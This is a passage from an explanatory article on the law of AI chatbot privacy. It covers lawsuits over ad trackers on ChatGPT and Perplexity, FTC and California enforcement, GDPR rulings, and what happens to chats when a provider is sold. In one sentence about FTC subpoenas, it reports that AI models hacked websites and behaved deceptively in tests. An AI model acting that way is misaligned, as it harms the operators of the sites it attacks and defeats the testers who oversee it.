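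The Court asked whether the harm resembled one that American courts have traditionally recognized, and gave the disclosure of private information as an example. That should help a user whose chats reached an advertising company. It would help much less if the provider broke its promise but nobody outside the company saw the data.

Since then, judges have often asked how private the disclosed information was. Microsoft had recorded a woman's visit to a pet supplies website with Clarity, the session replay tool that researchers later found collecting prompts on three chatbots. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected her claim, seeing nothing embarrassing or intimate in the recording. Mondaq describes a later ruling on a ticket-resale site, where the plaintiff complained that three companies had received identifying data they could add to existing profiles of him. The judge held that this "does not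 resemble any traditional common-law privacy tort". Drivers also lost a case about the Meta Pixel on the website of California's Department of Motor Vehicles because they hadn't shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*.

The user has to show that private information, such as a chat title like "Lump under left arm", left her own browser. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of using Gemini to track people's emails, chats and video calls, partly because the users had given too little detail about what Google accessed. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* notes that the users may try again. Most people don't record their browser's traffic, so they would have to reconstruct the evidence later or get it from the provider.

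State courts don't have to apply the *TransUnion* test, but a user who sues there for breach of contract must still show damages. Damages are meant to put her where she would have been if the company had kept its word, which normally means replacing money she lost. In 2005 a New York judge dismissed a case against the airline JetBlue, which had passed passenger records to a defense contractor, even though she accepted that its privacy policy might be a contract. The passengers had lost no money, and there was no market in which they could have sold their own records.

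OpenAI's 2024 terms also capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. If the cap held, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, and a free user at most $100.

### Why users sue for wiretapping instead

Wiretap laws avoid much of this. A user doesn't have to prove that a privacy policy is a contract or put a price on her data, because the statutes set the damages. The claims in the ChatGPT cases come from one federal law and two sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which dates from 1967:

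| | Federal Wiretap Act | California, section 631 | California, section 632 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Intentionally intercepting the contents of a communication | Reading the contents of a message in transit, or helping someone else do so | Recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication |
| Whose consent makes it legal | One party's, unless the purpose is a crime or tort | All parties' | All parties' |
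| Damages without proof of loss | $10,000, or $100 a day if that is more | $5,000 per violation | $5,000 per violation |

One violation for each of a million Californians would come to $5 billion in statutory damages. Few companies would want to risk that at trial, so a claim that survives the early stages can lead to a large settlement. But federal judges may decline to award statutory damages.

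The federal claim has a serious weakness because OpenAI is a party to a user's conversation with ChatGPT, so its permission may be enough to make Meta's interception legal. The user then has to show a criminal or tortious purpose, such as a further misuse of private data. This may be possible in health cases, because disclosing patient records can be a crime. Duane Morris reports that in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit revived a tracker suit against the eyewear chain Eyemart Express after finding enough facts about the disclosure of health information. But the federal health privacy law doesn't normally cover what people tell a consumer chatbot.

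The law also exempts interceptions in the ordinary course of a communication service's business. In January, a dental company and its phone provider defeated a federal claim over AI transcription of patients' calls because of that exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Heartland Dental, RingCentral Beat AI Call-Transcription Suit* (2026).

California's rules suit users better because everyone in the conversation has to consent. OpenAI can't eavesdrop on a conversation with itself, so the theory under section 631 is that it helped Meta and Google listen in. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) acknowledges that sections 631 and 632 apply to online communications "albeit somewhat awkwardly", and three questions come up again and again:

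- **Is the tracking company an outsider?** Some judges treat a vendor as an extension of the website, like a tape recorder, unless it actually uses the data for itself. Others ask only whether it could. A judge chose the "capability" test in a case about an AI that took pizza orders by phone, as Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) explains. Holland & Knight (2026) report that another let a similar claim against the call-analysis company Invoca proceed, while acknowledging that courts disagree. Meta would easily meet the capability test, since it runs an advertising business.
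- **Did it receive the contents?** A cookie ID alone would probably not count. A prompt clearly would, and a title that summarizes the prompt has a good claim to count as well.
- **Was the message in transit?** The Meta Pixel reads a chat's title from the page. OpenAI could argue that the message had already arrived by then. A user could answer that the tracker sends its copy while the exchange is still going on. That answer is weaker if the title leaks days later, when she reopens an old chat.

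Businesses have tried to change the California law. An early version of Senate Bill 690 would have ended private suits under sections 631 and 632 wherever a company had a "commercial business purpose", according to the law firm Fenwick. The version the legislature passed in August 2026 covers only a separate section on "pen registers", devices that record who contacted whom but not what they said. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) confirms that the bill leaves sections 631 and 632 unchanged.

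### The chatbot cases so far

| Case | Filed | What the users allege | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Noel v. Perplexity* | March 31, 2026 | Perplexity sent conversations to Meta and Google | Withdrawn on May 1; he may sue again |
| *Lim v. OpenAI* | May 5, 2026 | ChatGPT sent queries to Meta and Google | Reportedly withdrawn on May 13; she may sue again |
| *Couture v. OpenAI* | May 13, 2026 | ChatGPT sent queries to Meta and Google | OpenAI has asked for dismissal; no ruling reported |
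| Suit over outside reviewers | September 2026 | Other companies' staff read ChatGPT conversations without consent | No ruling reported |

David Noel said he believed his conversations with Perplexity were private, and alleged that complete and partial transcripts went to Meta and Google even in Incognito mode. He also alleged that Perplexity received advertising and analytics benefits in return, which is close to California's theory of a sale in the Sephora case. PPC Land (2026) reports that he dropped the lawsuit before any of the three companies had answered the complaint. A plaintiff can do this at that stage without the judge's permission, and Noel's lawyers gave no reason.

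Kayne McGladrey, a cybersecurity commentator, thought the withdrawal was "tactical rather than final", because courts had recently rejected similar claims, finding that the data was not in transit. That is a reasonable guess, but Noel may also have withdrawn because the judge refused on April 3 to let him continue anonymously as John Doe. People who sue because strangers saw their private questions may not want their names attached to a public case about them.

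Saje Lim's complaint against OpenAI was one of the first of its kind in federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). The only account of how it ended is p4sc4l's *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, a blog post written by ChatGPT. It reports that Lim withdrew the complaint on May 13, the day Amargo Couture filed a very similar case, but gives no reason.

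Couture, who lives in San Diego, says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances throughout 2025 and 2026, in a browser where she was often logged in to Facebook and Google. In Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), her lawyers allege that OpenAI chose to put Meta's and Google's code on its site and that this code copied her queries to the two companies. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has typed a query into ChatGPT's website, with a separate group for Californians.

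The complaint includes a recording of a request to Meta that contains Facebook cookies and a chat title, which PPC Land reports was "Super Bowl 2005 Winner". This is good evidence of how the tracker worked, but the title isn't sensitive. Couture will need to show that the tracker handled her questions about her health the same way.

Everything in Couture's complaint remains an allegation. Researchers independently saw ChatGPT send a chat title to Meta in May 2026, which supports her description of the technology but doesn't show what happened to her own chats. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If Couture defeats the motion, she will still have to prove those facts.

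In the September suit, two users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because people at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Even if this happens, it isn't necessarily a sale, because the reviewers' employers are service providers if they work for OpenAI under contracts that meet California's rules. The users object that they didn't expect strangers to read their chats, which a promise not to sell data doesn't cover.

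OpenAI faces other privacy claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action on October 13 over the company's collection of children's data, and that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the next day.

### Did users agree to it?

OpenAI's main defense in the Couture case is that Couture consented. In its first motion, in July, OpenAI argued that she had accepted its privacy policy when she created an account and entered prompts. In the policy, OpenAI tells users that prompts go to vendors and service providers, according to Shopifreaks (2026). Couture rewrote her complaint before Judge Marilyn Huff ruled. In the new version, she quotes OpenAI's publicity, which calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult every day, to show that OpenAI encourages people to confide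 in the chatbot.

On August 19 OpenAI asked Huff to dismiss the new version as well. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes its argument that it told Couture in its terms and policy that information about her use of ChatGPT, including her prompts, "may be disclosed to third parties". MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026) reports that OpenAI also relies on Facebook's and Google's terms, because she uses both, and describes the trackers as ordinary analytics and marketing technology. OpenAI says its policy makes no exception for health or money questions. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) gives a tentative hearing date of November 2.

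A company may be able to use its privacy policy to defeat a user's claim even if the user can't enforce that policy herself. To enforce it, she must show a binding promise and a loss. The company needs to show only that she gave permission, and clicking a button can be enough even if she never read the policy.

Chhabria's 2019 Facebook decision shows both effects. He let the contract claim go forward but held that many users who had joined between about 2009 and 2015 had agreed to let their friends' apps obtain their data, because Facebook's terms disclosed this practice. He remarked that California law required him to pretend that users had read the terms.

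OpenAI can also cite more recent rulings. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a claim that Meta secretly captured people's voiceprints, because the user had agreed at sign-up to let Meta use his personal data, as Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports. For the argument about Facebook's terms, OpenAI can cite a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision against people who sued after Facebook received data about their visits to cancer websites. The court held that they had consented to this through Facebook's own policies.

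Couture's best answer is that if the law treats her as having read the policy, it should treat her as having read all of it. Until April 30, 2026, OpenAI stated in the policy that it did not share personal data for advertising on other companies' sites. She filed her complaint two weeks after OpenAI removed that sentence, so the policy included it for nearly the whole period she describes. A careful reader would have learned that vendors might handle her prompts on OpenAI's behalf, but she would hardly have concluded that Meta could receive the subject of her medical questions together with her Facebook ID.

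The Ninth Circuit gave users some support in a 2024 case about Google's Chrome browser. Google's general privacy policy disclosed the data collection, but a separate Chrome notice suggested that the browser would not send Google certain data unless users turned on syncing. The trial judge ruled that users had consented. The appeals court told the judge to consider whether reasonable users, reading the documents together, would have understood that they were agreeing to the collection.

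Much therefore depends on what Meta was doing for OpenAI. If Meta's contract only allowed it to measure OpenAI's traffic and campaigns, OpenAI can call Meta a vendor of the kind the policy describes. If Meta could also use the titles for its own advertising business, the old policy doesn't seem to have allowed that. The contract isn't public, which is a good reason to let the case continue at least until Couture's lawyers can read it.

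### Consent and class actions

Even when consent doesn't end a case, it can prevent users from suing together. After the Chrome case went back to the trial court, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in June 2025 to let it proceed as a class action, because users differed in what they had understood or consented to. Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome Data Privacy Suit Can’t Proceed as Class Action* (2025) reports that she also saw no basis for an injunction, since the users hadn't identified a promise that Google was still making. The named users continued with their own claims, most of which survived another attempt at dismissal a year later, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*. Other Chrome users would have to sue separately.

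Other classes have overcome this problem. In August 2025, a jury found that Meta had broken California's wiretap law by collecting health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app, without their consent. A month later, another jury awarded about $425 million to people whose data Google had collected after they turned off a tracking setting. In each case, the company had given users much the same assurance, so a jury could interpret it for all of them at once.

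ChatGPT users are a more mixed group. Some have no account, some refused cookies, and the policy covering them changed in April. Couture's lawyers could choose a narrower class, such as Californians who were logged in to both ChatGPT and Facebook before April 30. That would give them a better chance of keeping the class together, but it would exclude most of the people they now want to represent.

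## Can regulators enforce it?

Regulators can punish an AI chat provider for breaking a promise not to sell user data, even where a user's own lawsuit would fail. The main US regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, is the national consumer protection agency. It can act when a company makes a false promise about data, or weakens a promise and applies the change to data it already holds. But it brings few such cases and usually can't fine a first offender. California's regulators can fine first offenders, and they have penalized several companies over trackers and opt-outs that didn't work. European law goes further, because a provider needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, whatever it has promised. But that law has been harder to enforce. In March 2026, a court threw out Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI.

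### False promises and changed promises

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A promise is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. If a provider tells users that it never gives their conversations to advertisers, but a badly configured tracker sends them anyway, the promise is false even if nobody at the company knew.

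It also doesn't matter much where the company made the promise. In guidance from January 2024, the FTC told companies that host AI models to keep their commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". OpenAI says on a help page that it will never sell user data. That page may not be part of its contract with users, but the FTC could still hold OpenAI to the promise.

The ban on deception doesn't fully cover a company that changes its policy after collecting data. Suppose a provider promises not to sell chats, and a user tells it about her miscarriage. A year later, the provider posts a new policy that allows sales, and sells the old chat. The new policy is accurate, but she can't take back what she wrote under the old one. The FTC treats this kind of retroactive change as unfair. Legally, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers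 can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

### From Hooked on Phonics to AI

The rule about retroactive changes dates from a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programs. Gateway had told customers, "We do not sell, rent or loan any personally identifiable information" without explicit consent. According to the FTC, in April 2003 it began renting personal information to marketers, including customers' names, addresses and phone numbers and their children's age ranges and gender. In June it rewrote its policy to allow this, but didn't tell existing customers and kept renting out the data they had already supplied until July 1.

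The rentals contradicted the old policy, so the FTC charged Gateway with deception. It brought a separate unfairness charge because Gateway applied the new policy to data it had already collected. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, summed up the rule: "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The injury the FTC (2004) described was modest and included unwanted direct mail.

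Gateway settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) barred it from disclosing the old data unless each customer opted in, and required the same consent before it applied any later material change to data it already held. Gateway also had to hand over the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

The FTC applied the same idea to Facebook. Alston Privacy recounts that in December 2009 Facebook made users' names, pictures, gender and friend lists public by default, overriding the privacy settings they had chosen. Facebook settled in 2011, and the order became final in August 2012. The FTC (2012) explained that Facebook would need a user's "affirmative express consent" before sharing her nonpublic information more widely than her settings allowed. Each violation could cost Facebook up to $16,000 a day.

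In the third case, the genetic testing company 1Health, then called Vitagene, changed its policy in 2020 to let more companies receive its customers' data. JD Supra reports that the additions included pharmacies, supermarket chains and supplement makers. According to the FTC, 1Health didn't notify existing customers or ask for their consent. In 2023 the FTC finalized an order that made 1Health pay $75,000 and get consent before giving anyone's health data to third parties, including data supplied before the change. The $75,000 wasn't only for the policy change, because the FTC had also accused 1Health of leaving genetic data unsecured and misleading customers about deletion.

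In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that the rule applied to them too. It said they might be tempted to share users' data with third parties or use it to train AI, and that it might be unfair or deceptive to start doing either and tell users only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms or privacy policy. It cited Gateway and the genetic testing company as examples.

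Common Dreams reports that in 2025, under the Trump administration, the FTC removed four years' worth of business guidance posts, including material on AI. But the January 2024 post was still on the FTC's website in July 2026, and the February 2024 post was still there in May 2026. Neither was binding. Staff wrote them to explain how the FTC reads Section 5, so deleting them would not change the law, but it would suggest that the FTC had lost interest in using the law this way.

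### What a provider may still change

A company can normally adopt a weaker privacy policy for future data, as long as it announces the change clearly. The Gateway order restricted only what the company did with information collected before the new policy. If a chatbot provider announces on Monday that it will sell chats written from Friday onward, users can leave before Friday, so the argument that the change is unfair mostly no longer applies.

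Old data is harder to separate from new data in a chatbot than in a mailing list. For example, a provider could have saved a memory about a user last year and updated it yesterday. Anthropic's 2025 exemption for old chats fits the FTC's rule well, but a chat loses the exemption when the user resumes it. The training switch was already on when existing users saw it, so it is debatable whether clicking "Accept" counted as opting in.

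OpenAI's April 2026 change looks more exposed to enforcement, because OpenAI made no exception for email addresses that people had supplied when it still denied sharing data for advertising. An order like Gateway's would have required OpenAI to get people's opt-in before sharing those addresses.

OpenAI has reasonable defenses. It emailed users about the change, so it didn't make the change secretly, and it says it shares limited data and no conversations. The FTC would also have to show a substantial injury, and some people might not mind if a social network learned that they use ChatGPT. Still, the email arrived on the day the policy took effect, and Gateway's customers suffered little worse than junk mail and sales calls. Based on its precedents, the FTC would have a respectable case, but it has not announced one.

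### Why the FTC is a weak deterrent

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. Users can send it complaints but can't sue under the section. The FTC also has many other responsibilities. According to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), the agency told Congress in February that it had brought more than 90 data security cases in all. Cases about retroactive policy changes are much rarer. The two examples in the 2024 guidance were 19 years apart.

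A company that violates Section 5 for the first time usually pays no fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties if a company violates an existing order or certain rules. In 2021, the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of getting customers' money back through the federal courts. A first case therefore tends to end in a settlement that requires the company to change its practices.

One example is the FTC's 2026 case against the dating service OkCupid. In 2014 the facial recognition company Clarifai contacted one of OkCupid's founders and obtained nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location data. The FTC alleged that the founders had personally invested in Clarifai, that OkCupid's privacy policy didn't permit the disclosure, and that users had no chance to opt out. According to Inside Privacy, Clarifai was not a service provider either.

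When OkCupid and its affiliate Match settled in March, Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make", according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). But PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026) reports that the companies paid nothing and that the settlement didn't directly address the photos. The companies agreed not to misrepresent their data practices again. In April, twelve years after receiving the photos from OkCupid, Clarifai certified that it had deleted them and said it had also deleted the models it trained on them.

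Enforcement is a more serious threat to a company already under an FTC order, but the FTC still has to enforce the order. EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a timeline by a privacy group that had complained about Facebook in 2009, shows no charges under the order from 2012 to 2018. In 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

Two cases from 2023 more closely resemble the problem of trackers on chatbots. The FTC accused the prescription discount service GoodRx and the online therapy company BetterHelp of sharing users' health information with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for refunds, and GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty under a separate rule about health records. Both orders also banned the companies from sharing health data for advertising, which probably mattered more than the money.

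### What has the FTC done about chatbots?

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, xAI and Character.AI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. Its main concern was children, but it also asked how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. It didn't accuse any of them of breaking the law.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review earlier orders and seek to undo those that unduly burden AI innovation. In December the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) calls this a "dual approach", in which the FTC now does less about what AI tools might enable but still pursues companies that deceive their customers.

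A false promise not to sell data is ordinary deception, so it should still interest this FTC. The rule about retroactive changes is less secure because it depends on proving unfairness. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, opposed the Rytr order from the start. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls his argument that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. A user can't avoid the sale of a chat she has already written, but Ferguson might not consider the resulting junk mail a substantial injury. Substantial injury would be much easier to prove if the chat were about her miscarriage.

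The FTC's most recent order about targeting ads from conversations came in August 2026, when it finalized settlements totaling $930,000 with Cox Media Group and two smaller firms (FTC, 2026). The firms had offered advertisers a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly chose ads based on what people said near their phones and other devices. According to DiResta, the FTC found no listening. The firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and they had falsely claimed that consumers had agreed to the listening.

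In July the FTC also proposed a policy on AI companies that distort their models' answers to serve undisclosed aims. A company could avoid deceiving users by disclosing such an aim, but not in fine print or in its terms of service. The proposal concerns the accuracy of answers, not privacy. But if the FTC won't accept a buried disclosure about biased answers, it would be strange for it to accept one about who receives users' questions.

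On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the subpoenas mostly concern AI models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC also requested marketing materials and documents about the companies' privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) but declined to say more. If the FTC chooses to investigate OpenAI's trackers, the documents could show what the company knew about them.

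### California can impose penalties at once

Two authorities enforce the California Consumer Privacy Act. The attorney general can take a company to court, and the California Privacy Protection Agency can hold its own hearings and impose fines. Both can penalize a first offense. Since January 2025, the maximum penalty has been $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves someone the company knows is under 16. If each affected person counts as one violation, a tracker that unlawfully disclosed the data of 10,000 Californians could cost a company $26.6 million.

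Actual settlements have been far smaller. Several since 2025 involved trackers or opt-outs that didn't work:

| Company | Date | Amount | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | March 2025 | $632,500 | Asked for too much information from people opting out, and gave data to advertising companies without the required contracts |
| Todd Snyder, a clothing retailer | May 2025 | $345,178 | Its opt-out tool didn't work for 40 days |
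| Healthline, a health information site | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Went on sending data to advertising companies after readers opted out |
| Tractor Supply, a farm and garden retailer | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Its opt-out form didn't stop the trackers, and it ignored browser opt-out signals |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied some opt-outs only to one device or streaming service |

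The agency made clear that relying on an outside company's privacy software did not excuse Todd Snyder. Small chatbot companies that add a standard tracker could expect the same treatment.

Healthline is the most useful precedent for chatbots. Its trackers sent advertising companies the titles of the articles people read, and some titles strongly suggested a recent diagnosis, such as multiple sclerosis. The attorney general argued that readers wouldn't expect this and that it therefore broke the Act's limit on using data for unexpected purposes. Healthline also hadn't checked whether the recipients had accepted the necessary contract terms. In the settlement, it agreed to stop sending advertisers titles that suggest a diagnosis.

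A chat title like "Lump under left arm" is at least as revealing as the article's title, because it summarizes what one person said about herself rather than a text written for every reader. If a chatbot sends such titles to Meta without a proper contract, or after the user has opted out, California already has most of the legal argument it would need for a case against the provider. Neither authority appears to have brought such a case yet.

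Penalties this size are unlikely to deter the largest providers. At the rate OpenAI reported, ChatGPT's ads would bring in the equivalent of Healthline's $1.55 million penalty in about 14 hours. The same penalty would affect a smaller company more, and the required changes can cost more than the penalty. California's rules also let a company sell adults' data as long as it says so and honors opt-outs, which no penalty can change.

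### In Europe, the promise matters less

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by contrast prohibits a company from using personal data unless it has one of six legal bases. The two that matter most for advertising are the user's consent and the company's "legitimate interest". To rely on legitimate interest, the company must have a real and lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the user's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

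The GDPR also bars companies from using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, a rule called purpose limitation. Suppose someone in Lyon asked ChatGPT about his debts in 2024 to get help with a budget. If OpenAI later wants to use that chat to choose ads, it has to show that advertising is compatible with the original purpose or get his consent. He has this protection in Europe even if OpenAI promised him nothing, whereas the FTC, under Section 5, would ask what OpenAI had promised.

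Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the limit would be €800 million.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that, under its August 2026 European policy, OpenAI relies on consent for personalized ads and on legitimate interest for generic ones. Generic ads can reflect the current chat and the user's location, device type and time of day. OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy what restrictions come with the free option without ads.

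The difference from the United States is mostly in what happens if the user does nothing:

| | United States | European Economic Area |
|---|---|---|
| Ads based on past chats | The user has to turn personalization off | The user has to agree first |
| Ads based on the current chat | Yes | Yes, under legitimate interest |
| Free use without ads | Yes, with fewer messages and tools | Yes, with unspecified restrictions |
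| Identifiers sent to partners that market ChatGPT | Allowed unless the user opts out | OpenAI's policy mentions only vendors acting on its instructions |

Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, writes that OpenAI asks users for consent before personalized ads begin. A European who agrees can withdraw consent later, but the withdrawal applies only from then on.

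Earlier disputes over Meta's ads probably helped shape the free options. In 2023 the EU's highest court rejected legitimate interest as a legal basis for much of Meta's personalized advertising. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that large platforms usually can't get valid consent by making users choose between accepting personalized ads and paying. It suggested also offering a free version with less intrusive ads. OpenAI's generic ads look a lot like that alternative.

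Whether legitimate interest covers these ads is unsettled. OpenAI argues that they help make AI available to everyone and help advertisers reach suitable users. It also relies on legitimate interest to measure ads for advertisers and to assess its own marketing. The best argument in its favor is that generic ads ignore the user's history, while the strongest objection is that a single chat can be more intimate than months of browsing. The GDPR also has much stricter rules for health data, so OpenAI depends heavily on its software to keep ads away from conversations about illness. As Cornelißen points out, the policy is OpenAI's own view of the law, and no regulator or court has endorsed it.

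European law can restrain companies even without a fine. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* notes that Meta left the EU out when it began using AI chats to choose ads. The company may have had several reasons, but the threat of European enforcement is the obvious one.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to fine a generative AI company under the GDPR. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million penalty against OpenAI after an investigation that began in March 2023. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante found OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not properly informed people; the case did not involve selling data.

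OpenAI challenged the decision. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) reports that the court also canceled an order for OpenAI to run a media campaign about how it trains its models.

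In its full reasoning, published in May, the court found that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, PPC Land reported. It did not find that OpenAI had followed the law. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no base in the EU when the Garante began investigating, but it had set one up in Dublin by the time of the decision. The Garante could appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, but no appeal appears to have been reported.

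Some accounts wrongly call this the only GDPR fine against a generative AI service. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, mentions another Italian case, a €5 million fine over the companion chatbot Replika. Two fines in four years, one of them annulled, is still a thin record for a law with such large maximum penalties.

OpenAI Ireland is now responsible for the data of users in the European Economic Area, so the Irish regulator would normally lead any case about ChatGPT's ads or trackers. It may already have relevant findings from Oliveira and colleagues, who studied trackers on nine chatbots, analyzed the results under the GDPR and the EU's cookie rules, and reported them to the European authorities with jurisdiction.

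## What happens to the conversations when the company is sold?

When someone buys an AI chat provider, they normally get the users' conversations too. Providers reserve the right to hand over user data in a merger or sale, and California law does not treat such a transfer as selling the data. American regulators expect a new owner to keep the promises made about old conversations, but it can write a weaker policy for new ones. WhatsApp made such a change two years after Facebook bought it. Several AI companies have been bought since 2024, and outsiders know little about what happened to their users' chats.

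### What the providers reserve the right to do

A business-transfer clause is the part of a privacy policy that lets user data pass to a buyer or successor. ConductAtlas' *Data disclosed in business transfer transactions* counts such clauses on 288 of the 352 platforms it tracks. These six chatbot companies all have one:

| Company | Events the clause covers | Can bidders see data during talks? | Notice to users |
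|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (May 2026) | Strategic transactions, reorganization, bankruptcy, receivership, or "transition of service to another provider" | Yes, "in the diligence process" | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Mergers, corporate transactions, bankruptcy and other transfers of business assets | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| xAI (December 2024) | Mergers, financing, acquisitions, bankruptcy, dissolution and sales of all or part of the business | Yes, "during negotiation" | Reasonable efforts, but only if the law requires notice |
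| Perplexity | Restructuring, mergers, asset sales or purchases, bankruptcy and other reorganizations | Yes, "as necessary while negotiating" | Not mentioned |
| Character.AI | Mergers, sales of company assets, financing and acquisitions | Yes, "during negotiations or closing" | Not mentioned |
| Inflection (June 2026) | Mergers, sales of company assets, financing and acquisitions | Yes, "during negotiations" | Not mentioned |

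*Your personal data may be sold or otherwise transferred*, WauLau's entry in a volunteer database of terms of service, is the source for Perplexity's wording. ConductAtlas quotes Character.AI's clause, which is nearly identical to the one in Inflection AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026). None of the six clauses requires a buyer to keep the old policy.

The clauses cover more than a sale of the whole company. Three of them cover financing, so a provider could show personal data to investors in an ordinary funding round. OpenAI could also use its clause to move ChatGPT's users and their data to another provider without selling the company. Anthropic's clause used to cover only data that Anthropic discloses in a deal, but ConductAtlas shows that since July it has also covered data that Anthropic receives, such as the user data of a company it buys.

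"Diligence" is the inspection a buyer makes before signing. Bidders usually sign a confidentiality agreement first and look only at totals, such as the number of subscribers. But apart from Perplexity's "as necessary", the clauses that mention negotiations contain no such limit. The most likely bidders for a chatbot company include its competitors, and only one bidder will end up buying it.

xAI's users once had a somewhat better promise. In its policy of November 2023, xAI (2023) undertook to make reasonable efforts to notify them before different privacy policies applied to their data. By December 2024, xAI (2024) was promising to try only where the law required it, and only for transfers to an "unaffiliated third party". It also said it would not otherwise sell personal information without updating its policy, notifying users "or, where necessary," getting their consent. Because of that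 "or", a new version of the policy might be enough by itself.

### Shares, assets or staff

How a buyer structures the deal affects who holds the chats afterward. Suppose a larger company wants Larch, an invented chatbot company with two million users:

| | Buys Larch's shares | Buys Larch's assets | Hires the staff and licenses the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chats afterward | Larch, under a new owner | The buyer | Larch |
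| Do the chats move? | Not because of the deal itself | Yes, if the contract includes them | Normally not |
| Main risk afterward | The owner has Larch weaken its policy or pass chats to sister companies | The buyer combines the chats with data it already holds | Larch runs short of money and sells the chats |

In a share purchase, Larch remains the same legal entity, so its contracts and promises continue, and users may notice nothing. But the new owner picks the managers who write the privacy policy. It can also get the chats as an affiliate, because providers commonly let themselves share data with companies under the same ownership. OpenAI requires affiliates to use personal data "in a manner consistent with this policy", but its business-transfer clause doesn't put that limit on a successor.

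In an asset purchase, the buyer picks what it wants, such as the brand, the software and the user database, and can leave Larch with its debts. A user who wanted to sue the buyer for breach of contract would first have to show that the buyer had taken over Larch's agreement with her.

A buyer may want only the data. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX had discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train Grok.

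Hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology, instead of buying the company, became popular with large AI companies in 2024, partly because it is faster and may attract less attention from competition regulators. The chats stay with Larch, but the licensed technology can include models that Larch trained on them, so the larger company may benefit from the conversations without receiving them.

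### What California and Europe require

When a third party takes control of all or part of a business and receives personal information as one of its assets, California does not treat the transfer as a sale, provided that the new owner uses the information consistently with the California Consumer Privacy Act. If the new owner wants to use it in a way that is materially inconsistent with what users were told when they supplied it, it must notify them first. The notice must be prominent enough for users to exercise their choices easily.

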